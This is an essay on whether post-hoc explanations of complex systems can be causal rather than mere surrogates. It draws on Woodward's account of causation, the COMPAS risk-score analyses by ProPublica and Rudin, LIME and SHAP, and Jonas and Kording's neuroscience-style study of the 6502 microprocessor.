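# Surrogate and Causal Explanations of Complex Systems: What Post-hoc Interpretability Can Achieve

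## What separates a surrogate from a causal explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a system's behaviour that someone makes after the system exists, rather than one its designers built in. The term comes from machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers ("weights"), which an automatic procedure adjusts to fit data. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so engineers train the network first and then ask why it gives the answers it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". People also have to explain weather, cells and brains after the fact.

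Researchers often explain a complex system by substituting something simpler for it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether researchers can do more than this when a system is complex enough, and use a post-hoc explanation to identify what causes its behaviour.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. An analyst collects ten thousand of the network's past decisions and fits a short decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to them. The tree checks the applicant's postcode and then existing debts, and it matches the network's decision on 96 of every 100 applications. This tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that someone uses in place of a system to explain it.

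A colleague instead takes single applications, changes one entry at a time and runs the network again. She finds that raising the income past a certain figure turns refusals into approvals, and that changing the postcode has no effect. Her report that income decides the outcome, and at what figure, is a causal explanation because it identifies variables in the system and correctly describes how the behaviour would change if they changed. The tree matched the network's decisions well only because people with high incomes cluster in certain postcodes, so a refused applicant who moved to one of them on the same income would still be refused.

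The tree's 96 per cent is its fidelity, meaning how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match the system's. The philosopher Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, writes the goal as M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the system and M is the surrogate. Fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs x, so a surrogate that scores well on last year's applicants may not match the system on applicants unlike them. Fidelity also cannot be perfect everywhere because, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, a perfect surrogate would be the original system.

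The colleague intervened, which means setting one part or variable of a system to a chosen value and observing what follows. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) uses standard notation to distinguish intervention from observation in machine learning. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. At the bank, the probability of approval is high given a wealthy postcode, but given do(wealthy postcode) it equals the approval rate for everyone.

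### Woodward's account of causal explanation

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward based a general theory of explanation on interventions. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) counts it among the dominant accounts of scientific explanation. An older tradition had treated explaining an event as deducing it from a law and the circumstances. But a flagpole's height can be deduced from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, and, as Angela Potochnik recalls in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, the shadow does not ordinarily explain the height. On Woodward's theory, this is because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while washing out the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged.

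On this theory "C causes E" is true if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probabilities of its values. The intervention has to be clean, in that it may affect E only by way of C. A randomised experiment is the model case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out what an explanation of E's having the value e then requires:

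- a true generalisation E = f(C) that holds under at least some interventions on C;
- the actual value C = c, from which, together with the generalisation, e follows;
- an answer, from that same generalisation, to how E would have differed had C been different.

Woodward's main requirement for a causal explanation is that it answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has strength λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Coulomb's law yields this formula, as well as the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. By the same test, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he fails to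 become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either.

Generalisations differ in the range of interventions under which they hold. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring resists a stretch X, but it fails when the stretch is large enough to break the spring. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider range of interventions, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become large. Woodward calls this property invariance, and because it comes in degrees, so does causal explanation. Causal explanations of trained networks or forests therefore do not need exact laws of nature.

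The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake raise an objection that bears directly on complex systems. They hold that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed explanation is always best, so the best account of a gas would track every molecule. Woodward disputes this. Michael Strevens, who has a rival theory, gives a useful reason to resist the objection. If the question is whether a window breaks, most facts about the rock and the glass affect only the pattern of the shards, so an explanation can leave them out without becoming worse or inaccurate.

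Woodward's theory allows for other kinds of explanation. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) lists structural, statistical and mathematical ones. But a person who wants to change what a system does, or to know what it will do under new conditions, needs a causal explanation.

### A surrogate can also be causal

A model is a surrogate if it stands in for a more complex system, and causal if it correctly predicts the effects of intervening on that system, so one model can be both. Hooke's law, for example, stands in for the bonds among the enormous number of atoms in a spring and correctly predicts what happens when someone pulls it. Karimi mentions MaLESCaMo, a machine learning method designed to build causal surrogates.

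Even the bank's tree could become a causal explanation. Suppose the analyst shuffles incomes and postcodes so that they are no longer correlated, runs the network on the shuffled applications and refits the tree. The tree now has to split on income to keep its fidelity. Fidelity over a wide enough range of inputs therefore amounts to predicting the effects of interventions, as long as those interventions are on inputs.

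If an engineer switches off a single unit inside the network, the tree cannot predict the effect, however well it matches the network's outputs, because nothing in the tree corresponds to that unit. To cover such interventions, an explanation must state which parts of the system its variables correspond to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) treats support for this kind of intervention as a chief virtue of mechanistic explanations, which describe how a system's parts work together to produce its behaviour.

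### Three versions of "only a surrogate"

People who say post-hoc explanations of complex systems are only surrogates may mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

The boldest claim is that past some level of complexity, only surrogates are available, even in principle. Páez comes close to it. He requires an explanation to be a true description that someone can state, and he denies that such a description is always possible for the predictions of deep neural networks. In a nonlinear system, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so no single lawlike statement captures it. He adds that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings of the weights would predict equally well.

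Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend the opposite view, that adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, only harder to understand. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. A valid deduction of an event from a law and a few facts stays valid if we replace the law with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, even though the deduction becomes longer and perhaps unreadable. For a network that classifies images, they would accept a list of every weight, connection and input value as an explanation.

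Páez's point about verification looks weak when the network is on its developer's own computer. The developer can read every weight and so knows which ones are running, even if other weights would have worked as well. His point about nonlinearity is stronger, but it shows only that a compact statement may not exist. Erasmus and colleagues are right, but in a fairly weak sense, because a complete list of weights predicts every intervention on the network without simplifying it. Whether any much shorter description also does this is still disputed.

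A more modest position is that causal explanations exist but are too hard to find. A Google DeepMind team that had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely now says in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that anything near that goal is "far out of reach", though it does not rule it out. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanation to become harder, "perhaps intractably" so, as models grow. Karimi insists that explanations have a true causal model to aim at, but calls it elusive. One difficulty is combining local results. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), interventions on internal components give firmer local results than other methods do, but researchers struggle to combine many small causal effects into one account of what a model does overall. Another difficulty is how the systems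 are trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grants that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but attributes their lack of any guarantee to training that rewards prediction alone.

Another view is that every explanation is a simplified model, so all explanations are surrogates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adopts this as a definition and adds that a surrogate is meant to answer causal questions. Will Fleisher takes a similar position in *Understanding idealization and explainable AI*. He compares explanations of AI to idealised models in science, which misrepresent their targets but still give genuine understanding of them. These views are fully compatible with Woodward's theory, because a simplified model may still be right about what interventions do.

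A single short explanation that correctly predicted the effects of interventions on a very intricate system would refute the general form of the impossibility thesis. It would barely weaken the claim that such explanations take a lot of work to find, since this one might have taken a year to find and might not apply to the next system. No example could refute the view that all explanations are surrogates, so that view settles little.

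### Explaining a model and explaining the world

So far the thing to explain has been the network, but people often want to explain the world it makes predictions about. The bank's colleague found that income drives the network's decisions. This doesn't show that income drives repayment, because that is a claim about borrowers and she ran no experiments on them. Räz describes this as the difference between understanding of a model and understanding with a model. Karimi sorts everyday questions the same way, treating "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world and what a network's weights do as a question about the network.

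Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that success with the model cannot close this gap on its own. They describe a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the real phenomenon, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is a post-hoc explanation that approximates the model. Scientists check that h* is reliable, meaning that its predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes, and that g* is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computes. Neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

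They argue from three cases. In one real case, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but heat maps showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that mark left and right on the film. To test this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the networks' outputs much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers differed by source. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful throughout, but recognizing that a marker is not a symptom required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

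Now suppose the false clue never fails, so that patients' positioning on the table matches the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions, and researchers could not distinguish them with validation data from any number of hospitals. They could do so with a sick patient whom the staff had positioned like a healthy one, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would therefore have to create the case, for instance by editing an image, and to do that they must already know which part of the image shows the disease.

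The last case involves no false clue. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one shares its inner structure. Both models are perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the model with the shared structure and believes its explanation describes the world is right only by luck, because she would have had the same grounds for believing the other model's explanation. Oh and Jin also consider building causal assumptions into the model from the start, but argue that the knowledge then comes from whoever chose the assumptions.

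The argument holds, given its definition of reliability. Some of the gap would close if scientists also tested the model's predictions against interventions on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin agree that such experiments help, but count them as evidence from outside the chain. They accept that the chain alone can still suggest hypotheses worth testing. But they do not show that causal explanations of the model fail. The marker swap intervened on the network's input and correctly identified one cause of its output.

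### Four questions for any explanation

Four questions distinguish explanations that only stand in for a system from those that also identify what causes its behaviour. The questions apply to both a bank's network and a forest.

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? This is fidelity, and the answer should come with the range of inputs behind it.
2. Does it predict interventions? Someone has to set a variable to a new value, in the system or in its input, and compare the result with what the explanation implies.
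3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Two explanations are incompatible if they imply different results for some intervention, as the postcode tree and the income rule do. When the available evidence singles out one explanation, statisticians speak of identifiability.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? An explanation may be right about everything it covers and cover a tenth of what the system does.

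## A criminal risk score explained by a second model

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about bail and parole. It uses questionnaire answers and details from criminal records to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, there are 137 questions, none of them about race. The maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, did not publish the calculation.

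ProPublica therefore built a second model to explain the first. It obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the logistic regression that ProPublica then fitted to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person and turns the total into the probability that COMPAS had rated that person a medium or high risk.

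The weight for being black was 0.477. Under ProPublica's equation, a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and does not reoffend within two years has a 17.9 per cent chance of a medium or high score. A black man with the same details has a 25.9 per cent chance, which is 45 per cent higher. This is the basis of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later crimes.

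The same equation has a weight of 0.686 for people who went on to reoffend within two years. COMPAS cannot have used that information, because the offences had not happened yet. Presumably people who later reoffend also tend to answer the questionnaire differently, and because ProPublica did not have those answers, their effect appears in the weight for reoffending. Race could have got its weight in the same way.

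Another of ProPublica's findings needed no second model, because it concerned only the score's outputs. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica's critics concentrated on what it had inferred about the score itself. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed faulty statistics for that conclusion and denied that ProPublica had shown COMPAS itself to be biased.

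### Reconstructing the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, traced much of the problem to age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose a score uses only age and flags everyone under 22, and that 60 per cent of black defendants under 25 are younger than 22, compared with 40 per cent of white defendants under 25. The score will flag those same percentages within the under-25 band, and a regression that adjusts for age only by band will attribute the gap to race.

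To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues started from the company's guide for practitioners. The guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum in which age lowers the score and a criminal record raises it. Somebody with no record, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. The researchers plotted scores against age and examined the lower edge of the points, which would be a straight line if the guide were accurate. Instead, the line flattens with age, falling by about 0.2 points per year up to age 22 but by less than 0.03 points per year after 48.

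They then subtracted this age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, once with race and once without. Including race barely improved the predictions. For the general score, their best method had a typical error of 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

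Northpointe's reply partly supported their hypothesis about age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company as calling the guide's equation "a clearly informal description" and placing transformations of the variables beyond its scope. The evidence for the hypothesis about race is weaker. A feature can have a real effect and still reduce the average error only a little. The reconstruction is also a surrogate fitted to records, and they say only COMPAS's designers could check it. They do establish that an accurate model that includes race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, since a model without race is almost as accurate.

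A COMPAS score cannot depend on race directly, because race is not one of the inputs. It could still depend on race indirectly, through answers that correlate with race, such as whether a parent has been in prison. How much weight the score gives to those answers is an open question.

### How to fit a surrogate

ProPublica and its critics had only existing records to work with, but an analyst who can run the system has better options. She can build a global surrogate, a simple model meant to cover every input, like the bank's decision tree. To do this, she runs the system on a large set of inputs and fits the surrogate to the system's outputs rather than to actual outcomes. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which a tree with only seven end points matches a more complicated model on 92 per cent of inputs.

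A local surrogate covers only inputs close to one case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a widely used way of building one. For a refused loan application x, it works like this:

1. Make many altered copies z of the application, with different salaries, debts and so on.
2. Run the system f on every copy and record the output f(z).
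3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the more closely the copy resembles x.
4. Find a linear formula g that uses few features and keeps the total of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² small.
5. Report the features in g and how strongly each one counts for or against approval.

LIME intervenes on a system by changing its inputs and running it again, which ProPublica could not do. For photographs, it greys out parts of the image instead of changing salaries. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated wolves from huskies and found that the classifier relied on snow in the background.

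LIME's answer depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates to samples from circles of different sizes around a single point. One of the two features had a positive weight in the largest circle but a negative weight in smaller ones, where the surrogates matched the network better. Both answers can be right, because a feature can lower the network's output close to the point and raise it over a wider area. But someone who receives one answer without the size of the circle could easily act on the wrong one.

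Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off between a surrogate's fidelity, simplicity and coverage, which is the size of the region it is supposed to describe. A simple model can match an intricate system closely over a small region or roughly over a large one. A model that matches it closely over a large region usually has to be complicated, which makes it hard to learn anything from. A formula that holds only for applicants almost identical to one person is of little use to anyone else.

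### A surrogate that relies on the wrong feature

Suppose a score uses only a defendant's number of earlier arrests, and flags him as high risk if he has three or more. The 1,000 defendants in a city come from two neighbourhoods, and arrests are much more common in the southern one.

| | Three or more arrests (flagged) | Fewer than three (not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| South | 450 | 50 |
| North | 50 | 450 |

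An analyst who has no data on arrests fits the rule "flag everyone from the south". The rule agrees with the score on 450 southerners and 450 northerners, so its fidelity is 90 per cent. If she changes the neighbourhood to "north" in the files of all 500 southerners, the rule's output changes for all of them, but the score changes for none. If she instead reassigns neighbourhoods by tossing a coin, so that they no longer correlate with arrests, the rule agrees with the score on only about 500 of the 1,000 people, no better than guessing.

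### Must such explanations be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because a perfect one would replace the original model. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the explanations are incorrect, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

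Rudin's point about perfect fidelity is weaker than it looks. Two very different calculations can give the same answer for every input, so an intricate model might have a short equivalent that nobody has found. Rudin responds that such a model would count as interpretable. But then she is saying only that a model with no short equivalent has no short and perfect explanation. This is trivially true, although theorems on how short an explanation can be show that many functions have no short equivalent.

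Whether an imperfect explanation is false or only incomplete depends on what it claims and where it fails. Suppose another surrogate for the invented score flags people with four or more arrests. If 150 of the 500 people whom the score flags have exactly three arrests, this surrogate agrees with the score on 850 people, fewer than the neighbourhood rule does. It is still the better explanation, because it uses the right variable and correctly implies that someone with five arrests would not be flagged if he had only one. It is wrong only about people with exactly three arrests, so it is false as a claim about everybody but true, though incomplete, as a claim about people with any other number of arrests. Restricting the neighbourhood rule in this way would not make it true, because it would be wrong about the effect of moving house even if it matched the score on all 1,000 people.

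So the 90 per cent argument fails, because it counts more heavily against the better explanation. Rudin also argues, correctly, that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using completely different features. Her example is a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, fitted to a model that uses only age and criminal history. She proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and the neighbourhood rule is a good example.

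An explanation can also be useless because it is incomplete. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output. Rudin gives an example in which the map for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". Even if both maps are accurate, they don't help anyone understand why the classifier scores one label above the other.

### Replies from Fleisher and Páez

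Fleisher, who compares surrogates to idealised models in science, grants that surrogates compute something different from the system they explain and that the outputs sometimes differ, but he denies that this prevents people from understanding the system. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet it predicts to a good approximation how compressing a gas changes its pressure. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Fleisher regards a LIME weight of zero as a similar simplification, from which people can learn that small changes to that feature hardly matter.

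Fleisher's defence doesn't cover every surrogate. He requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns, in Woodward's sense of what changes under intervention. Unlike the gas law, the neighbourhood rule contains no such information, so it is just a mistake. LIME has a better chance of meeting the requirement because it tests altered inputs. But Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP, another popular method, can disagree about which features mattered for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare now. He maintains only that nothing rules out such uses in principle.

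In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez rejects the comparison between surrogates and scientific idealisations. A physicist who leaves out friction to simplify a calculation hopes to put it back one day, but putting everything back into a surrogate would just return the opaque model. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference to a phenomenon. He argues that we can't claim surrogates do this, because the usual methods generate many equally accurate surrogates with different features. He regards the simplest surrogates as toy models, which are valuable because they help people use the system. His earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had dropped the requirement that the things people use to understand a model be true.

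Páez probably concedes too much. He measures understanding partly by whether people can correctly infer what would happen if things were different. For example, he suggests that patients could use a decision tree extracted from a model of diabetes risk to see which changes of habit would improve their rating. Suppose the tree includes tobacco only because smokers tend to have some other feature that the model uses. A patient who gives up smoking will then keep the same rating. The tree must correctly predict the effects of interventions for patients to use it as Páez suggests. He accepts that surrogates don't provide the necessary causal information by themselves, and recommends them as a first step towards finding it. He also says that surrogates have no known ground truth to match, but this is doubtful when somebody can change the tobacco entry and rerun the model.

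### A limit on dividing up the credit

A mathematical result also favours running the model again. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, divide the credit for an output among the input features, so that income might get +0.3 and debt −0.1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods of this kind that satisfy two conditions:

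- completeness, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for some baseline, such as an average applicant;
- linearity, which means that if one model is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

They proved that any such method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet that requirement. The result applies to common uses of these methods, including detecting reliance on spurious features and telling someone what to change to get a different decision.

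A model with a single input shows how completeness can cause the problem. Say the output is 0 at a baseline income of 20 and 1 at the applicant's income of 50. Completeness requires the credit for income to be 1, whether the output goes up or down as income rises from 50 to 51. Running the model at 51 would show which happens. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once somebody has specified the question exactly, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform more complex attribution methods.

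The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. It does not directly cover LIME, whose weights need not add up in the required way. It is still a serious objection to inferring a model's behaviour from a list of credits. It does not show that the causes of a network's outputs are undiscoverable, because the approach that does better is to intervene on the inputs.

### Secrecy and intricacy

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box, models too complicated for anyone to understand and proprietary models. COMPAS looks like the proprietary kind. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described it as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features and said that every agency using it already had full access to its variables and scoring. Outsiders, however, could not settle how many inputs it had. In 2018 equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the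 risk assessment used six inputs and that most of the 137 served to assess defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score alone, perhaps because they count separately the answers that the company combines.

If the company's description is right, its staff could have written a complete causal explanation of the score on a single page. COMPAS is therefore poor evidence that complex systems can be explained only by surrogates. It does show that records of inputs and outputs can be insufficient to identify the causes of a score, even when the formula is simple. Anyone who can observe a complex system but not change it faces the same difficulty.

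Rudin proposes replacing black boxes in such decisions with models that people can read. She cites a three-rule model that predicts arrest as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anybody with more than three. Replacing the black box is sensible for courts, but it does not explain COMPAS, and it is impossible for natural systems such as brains or forests.

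### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? Reasonably well. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and agreed that a model with race predicts COMPAS well, although ProPublica's table of weights gives no rate of agreement.
2. Does it predict interventions? Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues could find out, because they had no way to submit an altered questionnaire and see the new score.
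3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Almost. Besides their own models with and without race, Rudin and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which searched among all the close approximations to COMPAS for those that depend on race the most and the least.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Quite a lot. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. In their reconstruction, the general score falls by about 1.5 points between the ages of 20 and 60, and a typical error of about 0.5 points remains after they add criminal history and race.

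## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a microprocessor and already knew how it worked. They could record every part of it and change any part, whereas nobody outside Northpointe could alter a COMPAS questionnaire and rerun the score.

The system was the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every connection. They used this map to build a simulation that computes the state of every transistor from moment to moment, accurately enough to run old video games.

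Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods give correct explanations, because nobody knows how a brain works. Engineers know exactly how the 6502 microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the relevant parts of the chip. Each register holds one number, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience, applied to the chip, would produce a description like this.

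### Recording the chip

The study treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and the joystick hardware had not been reconstructed. The chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds.

The analysis began with the chip's connectome, the neuroscientists' term for a complete wiring diagram. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor around three of the registers, including one that stores information between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting does not show what the circuits compute.

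Neurons communicate largely by electrical pulses called spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They then plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's rate of spiking varies with some feature of the world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. None of the five they display has any direct role in setting brightness. Their switching probably varied with the stage of the game, as did the picture.

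Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, as pairs of neurons often are, yet a model that treated them as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, though neuroscientists have taken similar rhythms in the brain as clues to how its regions communicate.

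Granger causality did somewhat better. It tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. Despite its name, it involves no interventions. It correctly detected that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall*, and during *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

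Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip, but knowing that it has a clock explains little about how it computes.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

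The remaining method did use interventions. Neuroscientists study lesions, or damage to particular parts of a brain, to find out what those parts are needed for. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
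| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one too many, which makes no difference here.)

A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". On Woodward's theory, the causal claim behind the name is true, because intervening on that transistor alone made *Donkey Kong* fail while the other games started. Jonas and Kording nevertheless call the finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, and none is specialised for a game.

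Suppose the transistor helps carry a digit from one column to the next when the chip adds, and that only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before its first picture. If a programmer rewrites the opening of *Donkey Kong* to avoid the addition, the game will start despite the lesion. If she puts the same addition into *Pitfall*, *Pitfall* will fail. Someone who knows that the transistor carries a digit could predict both results, as well as which sums would come out wrong, while knowing only that it is necessary for *Donkey Kong* would not be enough to predict either result. In Woodward's terms, the explanation that mentions carrying is far more invariant.

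An explanation therefore needs the right variables as well as interventions on parts. For the 6502, these variables include the contents of registers and the outputs of adders. A register's content is a macro-variable, since one number summarises the states of many transistors. If an instruction adds 5 and 7, the result is 12, and if somebody changes the 5 to a 6, the result is 13, whichever game is running. A catalogue of lesions would need a separate entry for every transistor in every program. Covering lesions to two transistors at once would add more than six million entries per program, and none of the entries would describe addition. Researchers who switch off units in neural networks, a method called ablation, risk compiling the same kind of catalogue.

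The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar complaint about his own field in a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged components went with which faults. Brown (2014) retells the story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where an engineer would trace the components, draw a circuit diagram and then know enough to build another radio. Brown adds his own story, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

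The chip experiment suggests that Lazebnik's engineer had an easy problem. Jonas and Kording already had the full circuit diagram, and by simulating it they could predict the effect of any intervention on any transistor. This still did not reveal where the adders were. The simulation resembles the complete list of a network's weights that Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation.

The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis help to say what is missing. Marr held that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels:

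- the computational level, which is the problem that the system solves, such as adding two numbers;
- the algorithmic level, which is the procedure it follows and the way it represents the numbers, such as adding binary digits column by column and carrying;
- the level of implementation, which is the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as transistors.

The same algorithm could run on brass gears, and a chip could add by a different algorithm, such as counting upwards. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" connects a physical part directly to a picture on a screen and skips the algorithm that links them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains the failure in these terms and concludes that Jonas and Kording had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording say much the same. If they had known that processors contain adders,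 they could have searched for adders. This is less helpful for brains, because nobody has a reliable list of things to search for.

### Objections to the experiment

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are noisy and slow, they work in parallel on a huge scale, and a typical neuron has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor. Healthy regions of a brain can also take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences make the chip easier to study, because it is small, has one kind of component and behaves the same way on every run.

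This reply works better for some methods than for others. A processor's transistors run whatever program is in memory, so it is not very surprising that their tuning to pixel brightness meant little. If a region of the brain specialises in vision, tuning curves should be more informative there. Jonas and Kording accept that this may justify the method in brains, though they suspect the specialisation is partly an illusion.

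The experiment was also narrow. Jonas and Kording did not try every existing method, as Medical Xpress (2017) pointed out. They also used each method separately, whereas a good experimenter would use each result to design the next test. And they never wrote their own program for the chip. If they had written one that only added numbers, lesions that spoiled the sums would have helped locate the adder, especially if they had compared the effects of the same lesions on a program that only copied numbers. They recognise this, but used games because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform one isolated computation. Their results therefore count against routine use of these methods on complicated behaviour, but do not show that a cleverer series of interventions would have missed the adders.

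Engineers have a short, correct causal explanation of the 6502, which undergraduates learn, so the chip does not support the view that complex systems allow only surrogates. But its designers put the registers and adders there on purpose and could tell everyone else about them. It remains an open question whether an outsider could have found the same explanation from the chip alone.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

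The natural system closest to the chip is probably *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny roundworm with 302 neurons. Jonas and Kording consider the 6502 more like this worm than like a mouse in scale and specialisation. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that nobody had managed to simulate its whole nervous system. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong or how fast the connections are, or what each neuron does with its inputs.

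Haspel and colleagues, who include Kording, proposed to find out by stimulating every neuron, alone and in combinations, while recording all the others. This would give biologists a working simulation, which is roughly what Jonas and Kording had for the chip before they started. Haspel and colleagues agree that somebody would then have to interpret the simulation by running experiments on it and looking for computations such as decisions and memory.

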